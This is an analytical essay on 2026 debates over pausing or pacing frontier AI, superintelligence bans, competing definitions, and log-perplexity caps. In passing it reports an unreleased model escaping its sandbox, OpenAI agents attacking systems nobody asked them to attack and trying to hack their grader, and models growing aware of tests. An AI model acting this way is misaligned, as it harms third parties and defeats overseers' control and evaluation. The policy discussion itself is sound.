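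Sanders ignored the condition when he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg on 10 August 2026. He said new stories appeared almost every day about their companies losing control of AI, and gave the first use of AI to create new viruses as one example (Sanders, 2026). According to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), he told them to "stand by your words" and pause, and warned that lawmakers would step in if they did not.

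Eight days later, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI has since described a pause in September, so there may have been two pauses. Either way, a leading company paused without waiting for its rivals, though Altman still wanted them to join. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, wrote on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories, and that agreement might be hard to reach.

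Altman made a related admission in an interview the same week that Sanders and Casar announced their bill. He said he was "in awe" of OpenAI's progress but that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", Common Dreams reported. He was not responding to the bill, but his remark strongly supports the sponsors' case for a pause.

### Leaving it to each company

Zuckerberg does not want a coordinated slowdown. In a post on 15 September 2026, he argued that people will not use agents that don't do what they're asked, so AI companies have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without first calling on everyone else to do the same. In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) compared this with the view of Jensen Huang, the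 head of NVIDIA. Huang thinks companies should pause if they find their product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

Customers do punish a company when its product fails them, but they have much less reason to when it harms somebody else, which is the kind of harm campaigners worry about. When AI agents break into another company's systems, for example, the victim is that company rather than the AI developer's customers. Customers also can't avoid a fault they don't know about, and a model that deceives its users may look aligned until it does serious damage.

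Zuckerberg also argued that Meta devotes a large majority of its computing power to serving people and does not race to build AI that improves itself. If so, Meta is doing less of what worries Amodei most, but Zuckerberg can change how Meta uses its computing power. Later in the month, he repeated his opposition to an industry-wide slowdown but accepted that companies could pause over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

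### Slowing down without stopping

The word "pacing" entered the debate in July 2026, when 1,134 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means slowing or staging development, without halting it, so that safeguards keep up.

Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that researchers could learn far more from today's models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce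 the danger.

Amodei had changed his mind about speed for two reasons. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

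His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult and need government support.
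3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides are complying.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But at a conference on 15 September, he said that even if AI were frozen, companies would be using perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. This gave campaigners for a pause a useful argument. If he is right, the world could stop improving models for some years and still have most of the benefits of existing ones left to gain.

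In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, he wrote, "we would stop". He then outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

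Anthropic also took some steps of its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei acknowledged that this wait was much shorter than the 60 days he had called for (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

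Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate is plausible because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and its rivals have no duty to wait. It also supports Amodei's view that one company can't pace the frontier alone.

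David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones. But Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even when they comply with a federal law. A company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for either.

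Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on both of those points but thought the plan too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even the industry's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them does not justify encouraging everyone to go faster.

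This disagreement about safety matters more than the one about China, because Amodei already accepts that democratic countries have enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If he shared Mowshowitz's doubts about whether anyone can build such systems safely, he would, by his own account, stop. Sanders doesn't think slowing down is enough. According to Stan, he said that when racing towards a cliff, "You don’t just ease up on the gas pedal" but "hit the brakes."

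### Limiting how smart superintelligence gets

Pacing limits only the speed of progress, and by early October some people in the industry also wanted to limit how far it goes. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that the idea was much discussed at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. OpenAI's Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. That month, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI still listed an automated AI researcher among its main goals, though it wanted people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every frontier developer to agree.

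Altman and Brockman set out their proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. They argued that AI should give people more power and leave them in control. They wrote that this belief is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

They proposed two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence can become, though the limits can rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second would require a company to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold of capability. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They favoured measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The principles would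 apply to all laboratories, so that the careful ones don't fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

They also declared that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Both men had signed the 2023 post, which treated the creation of superintelligence as nearly unstoppable. Now they were asking every frontier laboratory to accept that it might never build superintelligence. This is a real concession to advocates of a ban, although OpenAI can keep building as long as it believes people will stay in control.

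The proposal lacks most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They presented it as something for the laboratories to agree on and did not propose a law. The education writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

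Downes's criticism is a little harsh, because a limit that can rise is still a limit if someone other than the company decides when to raise it. OpenAI's 2023 idea of a yearly cap on growth would have let capabilities keep rising indefinitely, whereas a threshold would hold until somebody showed that it was safe to go further. But Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, because it doesn't give a number for the limit, so no company could break it.

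### Where the companies and the conditional ban part

OpenAI has moved close to the Future of Life Institute's conditional ban in two respects. Both would require developers to show that they can control superintelligence before going further, and both give the public a say. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

Under the ban, work on superintelligence would stop and would not resume unless scientists agreed that it was safe. OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and would stop only at thresholds that nobody has yet set. Amodei is further from the ban, because he would stop only if he became convinced that safe development was impossible. Experts are now divided, and while they remain so, he would let companies continue under supervision, which the ban would not allow.

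They also disagree about who should judge the evidence. The institute would rely on scientists and the public, and Amodei wants legislation and outside evaluators. OpenAI has left the question open. If OpenAI agreed to set its first threshold at superintelligence as the institute defines it, and to let an independent body decide when to raise that threshold, its proposal would nearly match the conditional ban. It would still differ greatly from the bill by Sanders and Casar, which would keep superintelligence illegal regardless of any evidence of safety.

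## Whether a company's stated goal can define what is banned

Legislators have to tell companies in advance what a ban prohibits. They could conveniently use the word "superintelligence", since companies chose it to describe their own goal, but a court would still need to know what the word covers and how an inspector could recognise such a system. Some critics also doubt that the companies are sincere about the goal.

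### Whether the companies mean it

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" in a book about the dangers of AI escaping human control. Technology companies have since turned it into "a marketing buzzword and technical benchmark", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. There is some truth in this. When Microsoft announced its superintelligence team, Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* listed other companies using similar language, including Meta, which had renamed its AI research arm. Such names appeal to investors and recruits.

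A company's spending and hiring don't settle whether it is trying to build superintelligence. Altman admitted in April 2026 that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, but he attributed the purchases to a belief in universal prosperity. That goal calls for cheap AI for everyone, which doesn't obviously require superintelligence. Microsoft was recruiting and investing in chips when it announced its superintelligence team, but a company that wanted only better assistants would hire many of the same engineers.

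OpenAI's dated targets are better evidence. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman also called these aims the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

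On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern target. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November the evaluation group METR published results that fit this description in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It found that the best public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days.

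OpenAI's own November figures are more mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). So OpenAI met its target, but the target was fairly low, since an intern can need direction and still fail often. The 2028 target is much harder.

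All this shows that OpenAI is sincere about automating AI research. It is less certain that OpenAI is equally sincere about superintelligence, even though Altman expected automated research to lead to it. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and it doubts that rapid recursive self-improvement is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Company records could settle the question, because they would show how much computing power goes to serving customers, how much goes to training successor systems, and what managers tell staff those successors are for. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and evaluators with that access could read the records.

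### Five definitions and one model

A company can sincerely pursue superintelligence without pursuing what campaigners want to ban, because companies and campaigners define the word differently. Checking a model from late 2026 against each definition can show how much they differ.

Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced this index, which is built from real paid freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The comparison below also uses a definition from OpenAI's 2026 policy paper, which Ars Technica quoted.

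| Who | What counts as superintelligence | Is Fable 5.2 covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | No |
| Sanders and Casar, summary of the bill | AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be made to | Quite possibly |
| ControlAI | AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation" | No, on the natural reading |
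| OpenAI, quoted by Ars Technica | AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI" | No |
| Meta | A personal system that knows its owner deeply and helps with the owner's goals | Impossible to say |

Fable 5.2 is far from meeting the institute's definition of superintelligence. Its work fell short of the professional's on almost 59% of the freelance projects, whereas the definition requires a system to beat every human, by a clear margin, at nearly everything. Jeffrey Ladish, a supporter whom Mowshowitz quotes, took the definition to cover persuasion, hacking and politics as well as mathematics and coding.

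A prosecutor would have a reasonable case under Sanders and Casar's summary. METR found that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. With the freelance projects and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis included, the range of tasks starts to look broad. Anthropic's lawyers would reply that a model that matches professionals on four projects in ten does not match them overall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on the same index, and the best agent of October 2025 scored 2.5%. The legal threshold could fall above or below any of these scores, because Sanders and Casar don't specify how many tasks make a broad range or whether the humans are average people or experts.

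The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to meet the standard. A prosecutor could argue that Fable 5.2 needs only better tools or some extra training to do so. If a court agreed, a commercial product would have to be destroyed, because the department would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors revised the comparison with humans before they introduced the bill, so the bill may not have this problem.

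A different problem with ControlAI's definition is that an inspector couldn't apply it by examining only the model. How powerful an AI system is depends on what people connect it to, so the same model might be harmless in a sealed laboratory and formidable with access to banks and weapons. The definition is also ambiguous, because "any nation" could mean the weakest nation or the strongest.

OpenAI compares AI with people who use AI tools, so its standard rises as those tools improve. The standard is very high if those people may use the system being tested, because they can always hand it the whole task. The system then outperforms them only once their own contributions make the result worse. OpenAI has evidently not reached that point in its own work, since its researchers still direct their agents.

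Meta does not say how capable a system must be to count as superintelligence. Zuckerberg emphasizes who directs the system, and in August 2026 he still held that the way to avoid the risks of superintelligence was to "distribute it widely", Gizmodo reported. Although Meta uses the word in the name of its laboratories, it has said too little for anyone to test whether it has built a superintelligence.

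The parties could narrow these gaps by agreeing on which humans a system must outperform, on what share of which tasks, and by how much. Until they do, a ban on "what the companies say they are building" will cover several different things.

### Banning an intention, an ability or a method

The most direct way to use the stated goal would be to forbid companies to pursue it. An inspector would then have to prove what a company's leaders intended. That would be easy now for OpenAI or Meta, which have published their aims, but either company could quickly rename its goal once the ban became law.

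A company could avoid a ban based on its stated goal by changing how it describes that goal. OpenAI softened its language in 2026, as TechRadar observed, but continued its programme to automate research. Microsoft could argue that its "humanist" superintelligence is not the forbidden kind. Anthropic would not need to change its wording, because it uses the term "powerful AI". A ban on intentions would also give companies a reason to keep quiet about their plans, and campaigners would lose some of their best evidence. The ban would not apply to a company that reached superintelligence by accident while trying to build a better assistant to sell.

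A company can't avoid a ban on a level of ability by changing how it describes its goal, because the inspector has to prove what a system can do. But the inspector can only test a system that already exists, and with superintelligence that may be too late. Tests are also becoming less reliable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects future models to be more aware of when someone is testing them, and the main current ways of auditing their alignment to work less well. If the law also covers systems that someone could easily modify, the inspector must prove what a modified version would do.

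Legislators could instead prohibit particular methods, such as training runs above a certain amount of computing, which the Sanders and Casar bill forbids during its pause. Or they could forbid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which Anthropic's chief science officer says developers must avoid (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Before a company finished a system, inspectors could check its records of chips, electricity use and training for violations.

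Computing power is easier to check than self-improvement, but it becomes a less reliable measure of a model's capability each year, because companies learn to train better models with the same amount. A member of METR's staff, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks that such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Self-improvement is closer to what people fear, but an inspector would have to judge when human oversight has become a formality, for example when a researcher approves a hundred AI-designed experiments a day. Legislators could add a general clause against any other route to superintelligence, but courts would then need a definition of superintelligence.

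Sanders and Casar combine the approaches. Their summary defines superintelligence mainly by ability and includes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules, while the bill's pause depends on computing. To convict somebody of an attempt, prosecutors generally have to show what the accused was trying to do, and a company's published goal would be strong evidence of that. This seems the best legal use for the companies' statements, but legislators would first have to define what is illegal without relying on them.

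### Whether the conditional ban is too vague to enforce

Besides objecting to the wording of the institute's 2025 statement, Dean Ball argued that nobody can show that superintelligence is safe without first building it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The ban would therefore need a "sanctioned venue and institution" where someone was allowed to build it, and the signatories would end up with a global body making the technology they wanted to prevent.

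Max Tegmark replied to Ball in a debate that Shapira published. Besides the comparison with child labour, he stressed how much harm superintelligence could do, which is a reason to accept an imperfect rule. He doesn't seem to think that precise definitions are impossible, since he had worked on one himself in *A Definition of AGI*, a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and others that is listed in the notes to the debate. But that paper is about AGI, and the statement still has no agreed test for superintelligence.

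The wording of the statement offers a partial answer to Ball. The institute requires a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely", which is a forecast. Engineers forecast whether a bridge will be safe before they build it, though people have far more experience with bridges than with superintelligence. Similarly, Pachocki has proposed that AI developers should not cross a common limit until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Researchers could test such a tool on existing models, which would give them relevant evidence without building superintelligence. The tool might still fail on a much more intelligent model, so this doesn't fully resolve Ball's difficulty.

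The institute would still have to explain who counts as a scientist and how many must agree. Naming a body and a voting rule would answer that part of the objection, but the institute would probably lose some signatures.

### Measuring the line

Pachocki proposes to base his common limits on log-perplexity "and other measurements". Log-perplexity is a score of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

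log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and n is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would score about 0.92, and at 50% it would score 0.69.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. Lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Models began making the recent breakthroughs in mathematics at about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 47%. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

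Developers may soon reach that range. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the recent rate, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.

The score is attractive for a regulator because developers can measure it early, after pretraining but before they teach the model to act as an assistant or agent. It also measures a general ability, so a company can't lower it by preparing for a particular exam. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged: scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to tests that people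 can act on, they don't reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Companies' averages are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with logarithms that add up to 84 for each. A company that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.84 and one that divides it into 120 scores 0.70, so only the second would appear to have reached Pachocki's range. Regulators could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would also need a common test text that no company had trained on, and OpenAI's private code can't easily serve as one.

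Progress after pretraining is harder to deal with because log-perplexity doesn't measure it. Companies teach models to reason and solve problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining scores but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in log-perplexity. If governments had capped the score just below GPT-4's level in 2023, they would have allowed much of the progress that followed.

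Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this gap. He compared 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same log-perplexity, later ones scored higher on a general index of capabilities, improving at about 52% of the rate of the best open models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and a cap might push companies to put more effort into the methods it doesn't cover. Kaplan raised this problem too, and according to Lorica he also warned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

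A company could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues note that somebody could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its log-perplexity would be infinite. An inspector would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. They still think a cap would be good and would use it alongside other measures, though they prefer other ways of pacing AI.

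Even an honest and comparable score would not show where superintelligence begins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator who set a limit at 0.70 would know when a company had crossed it, but not what the company's model could do. That uncertainty is tolerable for a temporary limit, which people can revise as they learn more, but it makes the score a much weaker basis for a permanent ban with prison terms.
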